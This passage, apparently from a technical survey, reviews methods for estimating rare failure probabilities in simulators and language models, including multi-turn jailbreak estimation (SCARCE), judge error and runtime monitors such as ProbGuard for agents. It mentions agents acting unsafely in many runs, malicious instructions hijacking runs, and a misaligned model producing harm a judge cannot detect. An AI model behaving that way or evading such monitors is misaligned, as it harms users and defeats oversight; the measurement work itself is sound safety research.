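The 2025 survey by Katz and colleagues also describes importance sampling for near-collisions, using the cross-entropy method to find the proposal distribution. The gain from this method can be modest. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle* (2018) tested a driving policy in a simulator that ran up to 30 times faster than real time on each processor. The cross-entropy method raised the total speed-up to as much as 300 times per processor, a further factor of about ten.

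### Ten rare events and five tools

*Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2024) reports on the 2023 edition of the tool competition whose 2020 results appeared earlier. This edition included a comparison on rare events, with ten probabilities to compute in seven models. Two models are networks of queues, three are systems of chemical reactions, and two are fault trees, which describe how component failures combine to make a system fail. None of the models contains a neural policy.

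DFTRES uses importance sampling. FIG and modes use splitting, although both fell back on plain simulation for the fault trees. A fourth tool, StormDFTRES, handles only fault trees and gave similar results. The fifth, Ragtimer, is a model checker that explores part of the state space and reports a lower bound.

The table shows the results after 30 minutes, with 95% intervals, for nine of the ten events. The tenth is the event in the first row with a time limit added, and its results were almost the same. Each row has its own unit, and a dash means the tool did not support the problem.

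| Event | Unit | Reference value | DFTRES | FIG | modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queue overflows before it empties | 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.23 | 9.2 ± 0.0002 | 9.3 ± 0.2 | 9.1 ± 0.8 |
| Same queue overflows within 565 time units | 10⁻⁸ | 9.00 | 1.3 ± 0.5 | 9.1 ± 2 | 9.1 ± 0.3 |
| Same queue, long-run share of time at overflow | 10⁻¹¹ | 5.64 | failed | 5.5 ± 0.2 | – |
| Seven queues, long-run share of time at overflow | 10⁻¹⁵ | about 7.57 | – | 8.8 ± 3 | 8.3 ± 0.4 |
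| Two chemical reactions | 10⁻⁷ | 3.06 | – | – | 3.0 ± 0.03 |
| Six chemical reactions | 10⁻⁷ | 1.70 | – | – | 1.8 ± 0.08 |
| Eight chemical reactions | 10⁻⁶ | about 1.20 | – | – | 1.7 ± 0.05 |
| Computer system fails | 10⁻⁴ | 2.20 | 2.2 ± 0.001 | 2.2 ± 0.05 | 2.2 ± 0.05 |
| Aircraft electronics fail | 10⁻⁵ | 1.00 | 1.0 ± 0.1 | 0.89 ± 0.2 | 0.97 ± 0.07 |

The first two rows show importance sampling at its best and worst on the same queue. In the first, DFTRES gave an interval about a thousand times narrower than FIG's. In the second, DFTRES's estimate was a seventh of the true value. After five minutes it had reported 0.86 ± 0.1, from which a user would have concluded that the probability was below one in a hundred million, when it was really nine times that.

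The likely reason is that failing runs can be longer in the second row. There, the queue can empty and refill many times before it overflows, whereas in the first row a run ends as soon as the queue empties. DFTRES works best when a few improbable steps lead to failure. One warning sign was that the interval became five times wider between five and 30 minutes, although it should have shrunk by more than half. This suggests that a few runs with large weights had begun to appear.

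Splitting was more dependable on the queues and could estimate a probability below one in a hundred trillion. It did less well on the eight chemical reactions, where the estimate from modes rose from 1.5 to 1.7 in a million as the run time increased, away from the reference value of 1.2. The reference value is also a statistical estimate, so it is unclear which is wrong. For the aircraft electronics, plain simulation with modes gave a narrower interval than importance sampling, because the failure probability of one in 100,000 was high enough for plain simulation to estimate well.

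The lower bounds from Ragtimer varied even more. For the system with two chemical reactions, it proved a probability of at least 3.0 × 10⁻⁷, just below the true value. For the system with six reactions, it proved only 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁸, about 60 billion times too low, and for the one with eight, 2.3 × 10⁻²⁸. A partial exploration works well when it captures most of the paths to the event, but the larger systems have too many paths for that.

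Exact calculation played a larger part than these results suggest, because eight of the ten reference values are exact. Computing some of them took more memory and time than the competition allowed.

The published results also make the tools look more accurate than they would be for a user who doesn't already know the answer. Each tool could run with default or custom settings, and where the two results differed by 15% or more, the table in the report shows the one closer to the reference value.

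No tool proved an upper bound on any of the ten probabilities. Storm and mcsta can prove upper bounds for models that fit in memory, but they took part only in other categories.

### The methods side by side

The last row below gives examples of small failure probabilities for learned policies. They come from different systems, so they don't rank the methods.

| | Exact model checking, with abstraction or certificates | Statistical model checking | Rare-event simulation |
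|---|---|---|---|
| What the user must know | The probability of every transition, or a formula for the system's response and noise | How to run a simulator and recognise a failure | The same, plus the probabilities to alter (importance sampling) or a measure of closeness to failure (splitting) |
| What drives the cost | The number of states or cells | How rare failures are and how long a run takes | How well the proposal or importance function matches the real failures |
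| Form of the guarantee | A proven upper bound for the model, if the algorithm is sound | An interval with guaranteed coverage for any number of runs, if the method is sound | Usually an approximate interval; a guaranteed one needs a proven limit on the weights |
| Typical way of failing | It runs out of memory, or the bound is too loose to use | It sees no failures, and the bound stays near 3/n | It gives a narrow interval far below the true value |
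| Small probability for a learned policy | At most 0.0268 with cells (Katz and colleagues, reduced model); at most one in a million with a neural certificate (Badings and colleagues) | About one fall in 110,000 episodes for a simulated humanoid (Uesato and colleagues) | The same humanoid, with fewer runs of the agent (Uesato and colleagues) |

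## Estimating rare harmful outputs of language models

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability based on the text so far, draws one according to those probabilities and adds it to the end. For a fixed prompt, this process is a Markov chain in which the state is the text so far and each step adds a token. The unsafe states are finished texts that a judge, usually a classifier or another language model, labels harmful.

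The chance that a partial text ends up harmful is the average of that chance over all possible next tokens. Exact model checkers solve equations of this kind, but a language model can write far too many texts for them to handle. In their study of iterative unalignment, Yang and colleagues calculate that GPT-2 Small, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, can write about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token texts. Researchers therefore sample texts instead. Importance sampling suits language models because multiplying the token probabilities gives the exact probability of any text, under both the original model and the proposal that generates the samples.

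### Rare outputs and rare prompts

A failure can be rare because the model seldom samples the tokens that produce it or because the prompt that triggers it is rare. A model that fails on one query in a million might have a one-in-a-million chance of failing on every prompt, or it might fail every time on one prompt in a million. In the second case, repeatedly sampling answers to an ordinary prompt would never reveal the failure.

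Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how often small models would output a particular rare token on prompts drawn from a fixed distribution. The models always output the most probable next token, so the only randomness was in the prompt. One approach was importance sampling over prompts. The other extrapolated from the model's activations, the numbers its neurons produce on ordinary prompts. Importance sampling gave better estimates than extrapolation, and both beat plain sampling.

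For rare outputs, *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) uses a method closer to splitting. The method learns to predict which partial texts will lead to the target output and allocates more of its samples to them.

In 2025 Jones and colleagues, whose formula for the chance of at least one failure appeared at the start, used a small set of test prompts to forecast the risk in deployment. They estimated each prompt's risk, then used extreme value theory (the statistics of maxima) to extrapolate from the largest risks in the set to the largest among many more prompts. Measuring each risk directly would have taken too many samples, so they used the probability of one fixed harmful text as a stand-in. The studies from 2026 are mostly attempts to measure the risk itself.

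### Steering the model towards harm

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) steer the model to create a proposal distribution in which harmful answers are more likely. They average the model's activations over harmful examples and over harmless ones, then add a multiple of the difference to its activations as it writes.

The weight of an answer is the product, over its tokens, of the ratio of the original model's probability to the steered model's, so small differences compound. A ratio of 1.05 at every token would give a weight of 2.7 after 20 tokens and about 10²¹ after 1,000. Angell and colleagues therefore let the steered model write only the beginning of the answer and then switch back to the original model, whose tokens leave the weight unchanged. They use the cross-entropy method to choose the switching point, the strength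 of the steering, and how much of the original model to mix in.

The tests covered five open models and 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass safety training). When Llama-3.1-8B always picked the most probable token, the judge labelled 1.6% of its answers harmful. When 10,000 answers were randomly sampled for each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

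Estimates from 1,000 steered answers per request mostly agreed with the fraction of harmful answers among 10,000 ordinary ones. But the smallest nonzero fraction that 10,000 answers can give is one in 10,000, which is a single harmful answer. That is weak evidence, because the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of a harmful answer then runs from 2.5 to 557 in a million.

The comparison also left out every request for which none of the 10,000 answers was harmful. For Olmo-3-7B, that was 82% of the requests, including those where failures were rarest. This distorts the comparison for probabilities around one in 10,000 or lower. If a request's true probability of a harmful answer is one in 100,000, the request is included only if a harmful answer happens to occur, and then the reference value is at least ten times too high.

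Some reported estimates are far below this limit. For Phi-4 and a request for ways to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate was 5 × 10⁻¹², 20 million times smaller than the smallest nonzero reference. There is no evidence that an estimate this small is accurate.

The results for paraphrases are more convincing. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each. The most harmful rewording of the request about gender raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer to 0.0015. In ordinary sampling, the paraphrases with the highest estimates did produce harmful answers relatively quickly. A low failure probability for one wording is therefore poor evidence that the probability is low for another.

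They also used the paraphrases to test forecasting. If F(τ) is the share of prompts whose risk is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts has a higher risk is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

They estimated F from 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases and predicted the worst risk among the rest quite well. But the random split put paraphrases of the same requests in both parts, so this did not test prediction on new topics.

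### Rewriting the ends of texts

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) applies transition path sampling, a method from computational chemistry, to text. The program starts with a complete text, cuts it at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It then either keeps or discards the new version.

Write φ for the score of a text, such as how hard it is to read. The program aims to produce each text with a probability proportional to e^(−λφ) times its probability under the model, so a negative λ favours high scores. If the texts have a fixed length and the model itself writes the new ending, the model's probabilities cancel, and the program accepts the new version with probability

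min(1, e^(−λ(φ_new − φ_old))).

With a negative λ, the program always accepts a text with a higher score and sometimes accepts one with a lower score. Dorman and colleagues run the program with several values of λ, then reweight the combined texts to estimate how often each score occurs under the original model.

They used TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories, and had it continue a story about a rhinoceros for 100 tokens. They measured the reading age of each text and, separately, its log-probability. A text that is hard to read is a failure for a model meant to write for children, though neither score measures harm. Many of the least readable stories were repetitive, and one contained the syllable "ru" more than 50 times in a row.

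For comparison, Dorman and colleagues generated 4.2 million ordinary stories, using about the same number of tokens. One story in that sample represents a probability of 2.4 in 10 million, so the sample can't check estimates for anything rarer, and it is already unreliable at probabilities well above that. For the rarest scores, they checked whether the estimates changed when they used only half of the steps. Some changed by almost their own size, and they conclude that these are probably correct to within an order of magnitude. This check can show that the program has not run for long enough, but it can't rule out that the program missed some kind of text entirely.

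Yang and colleagues later tested transition path sampling on events with known probabilities. It was accurate for moderately rare events but produced no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000. They had developed a competing method, but they gave transition path sampling 1.38 times the computation that their own method used.

### Copying the promising beginnings

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method from physics that is related to importance splitting. Suppose there are 1,000 partial texts, each with a weight of 1/1,000, and ten of them look likely to turn toxic. The method puts these ten in one group and the other 990 in another, and gives each group 500 places in the next round. Copies of the ten texts fill the first group's places, each with a weight of 0.01/500, and texts drawn from the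 other 990 fill the second group's places, each with a weight of 0.99/500, so the total weight stays at 1.

The model then continues all the texts, and the program regroups them at the next checkpoint. At the end, the total weight of the toxic texts estimates the probability of a toxic text. As in splitting, poorly chosen groups don't bias the estimate but make it vary more. Liu and colleagues group short beginnings by the model's internal activations, then switch to the judge's score once the texts are long enough for the judge to assess.

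The rarest event for which they published a comparison of methods was a toxic continuation of a story by TinyStories-33M. Of 1,048,576 ordinary stories, 13 were toxic, or 12.4 in a million. Each run of the new method used 14,336 stories, and one version's estimates averaged 12.5 in a million over 40 runs, about 1% above the rate in the ordinary stories.

The data can't support that degree of accuracy. Thirteen toxic stories give a 95% interval of 6.6 to 21.2 in a million for the reference value. Individual runs had a standard deviation of 20.7 in a million, so the average of 40 runs has a standard error of about 3.3 in a million.

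The standard deviation is a better measure of the method's benefit. Ordinary sampling with 14,336 stories would have a standard deviation of 29.4 in a million, so it would need about twice as many stories to match the new method. By the same calculation, the two competing methods, twisted sequential Monte Carlo and Angell and colleagues' steering, did worse than ordinary sampling on this prompt. Angell and colleagues had reported that steering needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, so the benefit seems to depend heavily on the event and on how carefully the method is tuned.

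Liu and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests, using 1,024 answers per run. In the three categories reported in their main comparison, failures had reference probabilities between 0.25% and 3.8%, high enough for ordinary sampling to find them. The new method's errors were 14% to 26%.

Weighted ensemble sampling has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes. After sampling stories for another prompt, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold, which raised the reference probability from 44 to 289 in a million. The same weighted stories gave an estimate of 285 in a million. The competing methods gave 113 and 121 in a million because their sampling was based on the narrower definition.

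### Rare because attackers are rare

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies adaptive splitting to jailbreaks. An attacking model has up to 20 turns to get a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B. A safety classifier, Llama-Guard-3-8B, judges the answers, and a score from its internal activations guides the splitting.

The attacks succeed 5% to 25% of the time, depending on the turn. Wang and colleagues make failure a rare event by assuming that only a small share η of users are attackers and multiplying the success rate by η. If η is 0.1%, the failure probability is 50 to 250 in a million. At 0.01%, which they also tested, it is 5 to 25 in a million.

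When η was at least 0.1%, the estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average, although the reference values are uncertain by about 28%. The more serious problem is that the event is rare only because of the multiplication. A few hundred ordinary attacks would suffice to measure a success rate of 5%, so the result is little evidence that the method can find a failure that is rare in itself.

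The score also doesn't identify jailbreaks exactly. The method estimates the probability of a high score, A, and corrects it using labelled examples:

P(jailbreak) = P(A) · P(jailbreak given A) / P(A given jailbreak).

When Wang and colleagues switched to another style of attack, the old correction gave errors of about 42%. A new correction reduced the error to 2.9%, but it required labelled jailbreaks from the new style of attack, and nobody has these for an attack that is still unknown.

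They prove that if no stage overestimates its own probability on average, the estimate is at most 1/δ times the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. Like unbiasedness, this gives a lower bound on the failure probability but no upper bound.

### Scoring an estimate of a tiny probability

The choice of error measure can change which estimation method ranks best. A common measure is the relative squared error, (estimate/truth − 1)². A method that always estimates zero, implying that catastrophe is impossible, has an error of 1. It ranks above a method that always estimates three times the true probability, which has an error of 4.

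Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a scoring rule with an adjustable penalty for underestimates. If q is the true probability and p the estimate, the loss is

∫ (t − q)/(t + ε)^α dt, from t = q to t = p.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The rule is proper, which means that a forecaster can't improve their expected score by reporting something other than their honest estimate. A larger α makes underestimates count for more. Ignoring ε and scaling the loss so that it depends only on p/q gives these values:

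| α | Estimate ten times too low | Estimate ten times too high |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (squared error) | 0.4 | 40.5 |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 (Itakura–Saito loss) | 6.7 | 1.4 |

Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which is infinite for an estimate of zero. To avoid infinite losses, they rescaled each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a real user would not know. Parulekar and Liu found that without this rescaling, importance sampling over prompts often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens.

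Their own method applies adaptive splitting to the activations in the model's last layer. For each activation, it measures how far the target token is from being the model's top choice. It discards the furthest activations, copies the rest and changes the copies slightly. Because the changed activations don't come from actual prompts, the method estimates their plausibility from a distribution fitted to ordinary activations. A poor fit in the tails makes the probability estimate wrong, and Parulekar and Liu traced some large underestimates to this problem.

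They tested it on Wu and Hilton's models, which have one, two or four layers, using tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The reference values came from 4.3 billion random prompts per distribution. About 43,000 of those prompts would produce a token with probability one in 100,000, but only about four would produce a token with probability one in a billion, so the rarest reference values are uncertain by about 50%.

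With α = 1.5, the new method had the lowest loss on two of the three models and tied on the third. With α = 2, Wu and Hilton's method of extrapolating from activations had the lowest loss. It splits each activation into two parts and recombines the parts of different activations as if they were independent, which tends to make its estimates too high. The larger α suits a safety limit better because an underestimate is the more dangerous error. But a method that usually overestimates still doesn't give an upper bound on the probability of any particular event.

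Yang and colleagues prefer a measure that is easier to interpret, the 95th percentile of |log₁₀(estimate/truth)| over many repeated estimates. A result of 1 means that 95% of the estimates are within a factor of ten of the truth, and an estimate of zero counts as an infinite error. Even a result below 1 allows large errors. In the escalation chain with the hidden jump, importance sampling missed 87% of the failure probability, but its result would be only about 0.9.

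### Checking estimates at one in a billion

Ordinary sampling can confirm a probability of one in 10,000 but not one in a billion, because estimating the smaller probability with a relative standard error of 10% would require about 100 billion texts. Yang and colleagues therefore choose events whose probability they can calculate more efficiently, mainly the appearance of a particular token somewhere in the next 10, 30 or 50 tokens.

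For each ordinary text, they add up the probabilities that the model gave the target token at each position, stopping once the token has appeared. The average of this sum over many texts equals the probability of the event, because the event's probability is the sum of the chances that the token first appears at each position. Texts in which the token never appears still contribute to the average. For their rarest events, this gave reference values with standard errors of about 1%.

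Iterative unalignment trains a copy of the model to make the event more likely and uses the copy as the proposal. Training maximises a surrogate, a smooth score that rises as the event gets closer, such as the average log-probability of the target token. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original model and gets stronger when the effective sample size drops too low. Unlike steering, the method needs no initial examples of the failure.

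The experiments tested GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2 on 319 events. Each model copy for the single-token events was trained on 38,400 texts. After that training, with 128 texts per estimate, 95% of the estimates fell within a factor of about 15 of the true probability, averaged over 60 GPT-2 events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 10 million.

For 50-token texts and events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, the method needed about 1,100 texts to estimate the probability within a factor of ten, compared with 92 million for ordinary sampling. Including training, the method used about 950 times less computation. Training is worthwhile only for rare events. For a sequence of three common words with a probability of 0.26%, the method used about 60 times more computation than ordinary sampling.

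These events are unusually easy to steer towards because the target token's probability is an excellent surrogate. When three tokens had to appear in any order, the largest saving fell to a factor of 11. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, Yang and colleagues suggest using a necessary step, such as the delete command, as the surrogate. A surrogate that is too broad wastes samples, but one that misses some ways of failing causes under-coverage.

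The table gives the smallest probability at which each study compared its method with a reference value.

| Study | Smallest probability checked | Source of the reference value |
|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 answers per request |
| Liu and colleagues | about 1 in 80,000 | 1,048,576 stories, 13 of them toxic |
| Wang and colleagues | about 1 in 200,000 | Measured attack success rate, multiplied by the assumed share of attackers |
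| Dorman and colleagues | at best about 1 in 4 million | 4.2 million stories |
| Parulekar and Liu | about 1 in a billion | 4.3 billion prompts, about four hits |
| Yang and colleagues | about 1 in a billion | Sums of token probabilities |

Both checks at probabilities near one in a billion concern whether particular tokens appear. For harmful content, the checks reach only about one in 80,000, excluding Yang and colleagues' simple profanity score, which adds up word weights.

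Most of the methods also need access to the model's internals, which outside testers often lack. Transition path sampling needs only the model's texts, and weighted ensemble sampling can group partial texts by the judge's score alone. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes another method that doesn't need this access and works much like adaptive splitting.

### When the judge is wrong

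All these methods estimate how often the judge flags an output, which is not the same as how often the output is harmful. Write θ for the true failure probability, s for the judge's sensitivity (the share of harmful outputs that it flags) and f for its false positive rate (the share of harmless outputs that it flags). Then

flag rate = s · θ + f · (1 − θ).

Suppose the judge catches 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000. If the true failure probability is one in a million, the flag rate is 100.9 in a million, so even a perfect estimate of the flag rate would be about 100 times the failure probability. If the model never failed, the flag rate would still be 100 in a million.

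The problem is less extreme when failures are more common. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives an example in which both the true rate and the false positive rate are 0.1%. With a sensitivity of 90%, about half of the flags are false and the measured rate is 90% too high.

The standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, solves the equation for θ. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains, this gives

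θ = (flag rate − f)/(s − f).

The correction is exact if we know s and f, but f has to be estimated from harmless outputs that people have checked. With n such outputs, the standard error of f is about √(f/n). In the example, people would have to check 100 million harmless outputs to make this error as small as θ. If they checked 100 million random outputs instead, they would find about 100 real failures, enough to estimate θ without the judge.

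*Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the safety limit instead of the estimate. A limit of α on the failure probability becomes a limit of f + (s − f) · α on the flag rate, where f and s are the probabilities that the judge flags a harmless output and a harmful one. If f is 100 in a million, s is 0.9 and α is one in a million, the tester would have to distinguish a flag rate of 100.9 in a million from 100. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines a small set of outputs labelled by people with a much larger set labelled only by the judge. Such methods can help with common failures, but a small human-labelled set contains too little information about f when failures are very rare.

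People can work much more efficiently by checking only the flagged outputs. In the example, 100 million ordinary outputs would produce about 10,000 flags, about 90 of them real failures. This check removes the false positives but doesn't find the harmful outputs that the judge missed.

For an upper bound, missed failures are the more serious error. False positives only increase the flag rate, so the flag rate is at least s · θ, and

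θ ≤ flag rate/s.

This bound is sound even if we don't know f, but false positives stop it from falling below about 111 in a million in the example. If the judge's true sensitivity is lower than we assume, the bound can be wrong.

Sensitivity can be low in practice. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that a judge for agents that carry out transactions with customers had a sensitivity of about 18% to 22% of failure patterns. With a sensitivity of 20%, n unflagged outputs would support an upper bound of 15/n instead of 3/n. If nobody has measured the sensitivity, a flag rate of zero gives no upper bound. Measuring it requires examples of the failure, which testers may not have for a rare catastrophe. Angell and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful behaviour that the judge can't detect.

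The flag rate formula also raises doubts about the estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4. The flag rate can't be much lower than the false positive rate, so the estimate can be right only if the judge wrongly flags at most about five in a trillion of Phi-4's harmless answers to that request. This is possible if nearly all the answers are similar refusals, but a sample of 10,000 answers is far too small to confirm such a low false positive rate.

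## Model checking of language-model agents

A language-model agent calls tools, reads what they return and decides what to do next. Each decision can depend on everything it has read so far, so an exact model has to treat every possible history as a state. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) uses the example of RepairAgent, a bug-fixing agent with 14 tools. It could make ten tool calls in 14¹⁰, or about 289 billion, different sequences, without counting differences in what the tools return. Asking the language model for its next action after each sequence would take more than 9,000 years at one second per query. Exact methods are practical only on a smaller version of the problem, and each way of shrinking it changes what the computed probability refers to.

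### A prompt for every state

The simplest way to model-check a language-model agent is to take away its memory. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb extend COOL-MC, which connects Storm to neural policies, so that a language model can choose the actions. For each state, the program writes a prompt describing the state, sends it to the language model and looks for an action in the reply. Storm builds and checks the resulting chain as it does for other policies.

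In Frozen Lake, one of their tasks, an agent must cross a 4×4 grid of ice without falling into one of four holes. It moves in the intended direction a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways. The prompt contains the rules, the current position and an instruction to name one move. In the other two tasks, a taxi must not run out of fuel and a trader must not go bankrupt. The table gives the failure probability for five small open models and for a network trained on each task, with the number of states and the total time in brackets.

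| Policy | Frozen Lake: falls into water | Taxi: runs out of fuel | Stock market: goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0.98 (17 states, 15,276 s) | 0 (6 states, 34 s) | no result after 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 (17 states, 13 s) | 1 (11 states, 13 s) | 0.15 (691 states, 678 s) |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 0.96 (17 states, 3 s) | 1 (11 states, 7 s) | 0 (48 states, 10 s) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.96 (17 states, 14 s) | 0 (11 states, 21 s) | 0 (94 states, 133 s) |
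| Mistral 7B | 0 (4 states, 0.5 s) | 1 (11 states, 5 s) | 0 (48 states, 8 s) |
| Trained network | 0.18 (14 states, about 0 s) | 0 (252 states, 5 s) | 0 (130 states, about 0 s) |

These models ran on a single PC and are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so their failure probabilities don't indicate how a current agent would behave. The experiment mainly shows that the method works and how long it takes.

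Mistral's perfect score on Frozen Lake is misleading. Its chain has four states and ten transitions, which is what we would get if the model answered "up" in every cell of the top row. The agent would then slide back and forth along the edge forever without falling in or reaching the goal. It would fail a requirement with the "until" operator, such as reaching the goal without falling in.

The computed probability also applies to the prompt, model and reply parser together. In the taxi task, DeepSeek-R1 gave no valid action in two of its six states, so the program used a default action there. Its failure probability of 0 may therefore be partly due to the default actions.

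The main obstacle was the time per query rather than memory. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, took about 15 minutes per state on Frozen Lake. At that rate, the million-state collision task that COOL-MC handled with a small network would take 28 years. At Llama's rate of about one second per state, it would take 12 days. Running many queries at once would shorten both times.

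### What a fixed seed removes

The software that ran the models did not provide token probabilities, so Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb fixed the random seed to make the same prompt always produce the same reply. The only randomness left in the Markov chain comes from the environment, so checking the chain cannot measure the probability of a failure caused by a reply that the language model would rarely sample.

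Suppose a language model chooses the moves in the escalation chain, giving a bad reply 10% of the time, and each bad reply takes the run up a level. With a fixed seed, the model has one reply for each of levels 1 to 6 and repeats it on every visit. A run can reach level 7 only if all six replies are bad, which is true for about one seed in a million. Storm would compute a failure probability of exactly 1 for those seeds and exactly 0 for the others. The average over all seeds is one in a million, instead of the 1.67 in a million that sampling a new reply on each visit would give, because a run that steps down from a level once will step down from it every time.

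Token probabilities would solve this for a model that answers with a single word, since the program could then include every action with its true probability, as it does for other randomising policies. For a model that reasons first, the probability of an action is a sum over all the texts it might write before answering. Calculating that sum again raises the token-level problem of estimating rare outputs, and involves chains over text like those in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*.

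### Policies that a language model writes

In a November 2026 paper, Gross has the language model write a policy rather than act as one. The model receives the environment in PRISM's language, the requirement in PCTL and the shape of a small neural network. It then writes every weight of the network in its reply, and the network isn't trained. COOL-MC and Storm check whether the network meets the requirement. If it doesn't, the model receives the computed probability and a sample of the network's decisions, and edits the weights.

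Writing weights by hand is possible because ReLU units can express rules exactly. For a whole number f, such as the amount of fuel, and a whole-number limit c,

max(0, f − c + 1) − max(0, f − c)

is 1 if f is at least c and 0 otherwise. If g₁ and g₂ are two such conditions, max(0, g₁ + g₂ − 1) is 1 only if both hold. A large weight from that unit to an action makes the network choose the action whenever both conditions hold.

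Gross tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro on Frozen Lake, a passenger-transport task and a stock market, running each model three times on each task. In all 18 runs, the first network achieved the best probability any policy can achieve. On Frozen Lake, this is a 0.822 chance of reaching the goal.

The check was still necessary. Gross took the six networks written to transport two passengers and checked them on three. Four completed all three jobs with probability 1, and the other two with probability 0. In another experiment, the taxi had to complete two jobs without ever carrying a passenger on less than 4 units of fuel. One network chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of states but met this requirement with probability 1, because most of its poor choices were in states it never reached. The language model then corrected the network using a list of optimal actions, which raised the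 37.9% to 98.4% but reduced the probability of meeting the requirement to 0. One round of feedback from Storm restored that probability to 1.

The guarantee covers the small network, so it holds however the language model came up with the weights. But the approach works only for tasks that someone can write as an MDP and a small network can perform. The largest MDP had 16,496 states, and the networks had at most two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Storm can compute an optimal policy for MDPs this small without a language model, and it did so to supply the list of optimal actions. To allow for Storm's numerical error, Gross counted a network as successful if its probability was within 0.0001 of the best possible. That margin is 100 times as large as a probability limit of one in a million.

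### Learning a chain from logged runs

An agent that needs its memory can keep it if the model describes its behaviour more coarsely. In AgentGuard, the developer lists a few states, such as "collecting information", "trying to fix the bug" and "fix succeeded", and every tool call counts as a transition between them. AgentGuard estimates the transition probabilities from observed frequencies, updates them while the agent works, and repeatedly passes the resulting MDP to Storm. In Koohestani's example, after RepairAgent forms a hypothesis, it searches the code 75% of the time and looks for similar function calls the other 25%. AgentGuard is a proof of concept, and Koohestani does not measure how accurate its predictions are.

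*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) defines states by yes-or-no conditions taken from the safety rule. For the rule that a household robot must not leave the kitchen for too long while the stove is on, the conditions are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. These three conditions give at most eight states, however long the robot's history is. In the paper's example, the logs contain 184 transitions from the state where the robot is in the kitchen with the stove off. The stove was on at the next step in 31 of them, so the learned probability of this change is 16.8%.

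A counter can record the part of the history that a rule depends on. For example, one traffic rule requires a car to start moving within 100 time steps of a green light if the way is clear. ProbGuard adds a countdown to the state, which turns the rule into an ordinary requirement never to reach a state where time has run out.

At each step, ProbGuard uses its chain to look up the probability that the run will stay safe from the current state, and it intervenes if this is below a threshold. In simulated household tasks, an agent based on GPT-4o-mini behaved unsafely in 40.6% of runs and completed 59.4% of its tasks. When ProbGuard stopped every run whose predicted chance of staying safe was below 0.9, unsafe behaviour fell to 2.6%, but the agent completed only 10.4% of its tasks. When ProbGuard instead added a warning to the prompt, the agent behaved unsafely in 14.1% of runs and completed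 47.7% of its tasks. These reductions are useful, but even the lowest rate of unsafe behaviour is 26,000 times one in a million.

### What the learning guarantee covers

Given enough logged runs, ProbGuard guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chain built from the logs has a failure probability within ε of the true chain's. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the household tasks would need between 530 and 100,000 runs, depending on the task. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues used 30 runs per task and say that this is too few for the guarantee. An error of 0.1 would also be too large to be useful for rare catastrophes. To reduce ε to one in a million, the Okamoto bound for plain sampling would require about 1.8 trillion runs.

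Learning a chain doesn't get around this. Suppose all the logged runs start in the same state and continue to the end, and the chain uses the observed transition frequencies. The visit counts in the logs then satisfy the chain's equations for how often a run visits each state, so the chain's failure probability is exactly the fraction of logged runs that failed, which is zero if none did. The chain is more useful for predicting the outcome from the middle of a run, which is what a monitor has to do.

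Those predictions depend on the Markov property, which the guarantee assumes. For example, suppose 1% of runs of the escalation chain are hijacked by a malicious instruction that swaps the probabilities of moving up and down, and the logs record only the level. Even with unlimited logs, the learned chain gives every run at level 3 a 45% risk of catastrophe, when the true risk is 0.015% for a normal run and 99.9% for a hijacked one. The chain gives the correct average risk from the start of a run, but a monitor that relied on it would assign the same risk to normal and hijacked runs at the same level.

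*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes a way to detect some of these problems. The method automatically groups logged steps into states by their features, then tests whether the previous state helps to predict the next one, given the current state. This test rejected the simple chain on all 15 sets of simulated logs in which the previous state did help. A second test, which only compared how long successful runs took, rejected it on none of them. Both tests have so far been tried only on simulated logs, and neither can detect a dependence that the logs don't show.

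### Events missing from the logs

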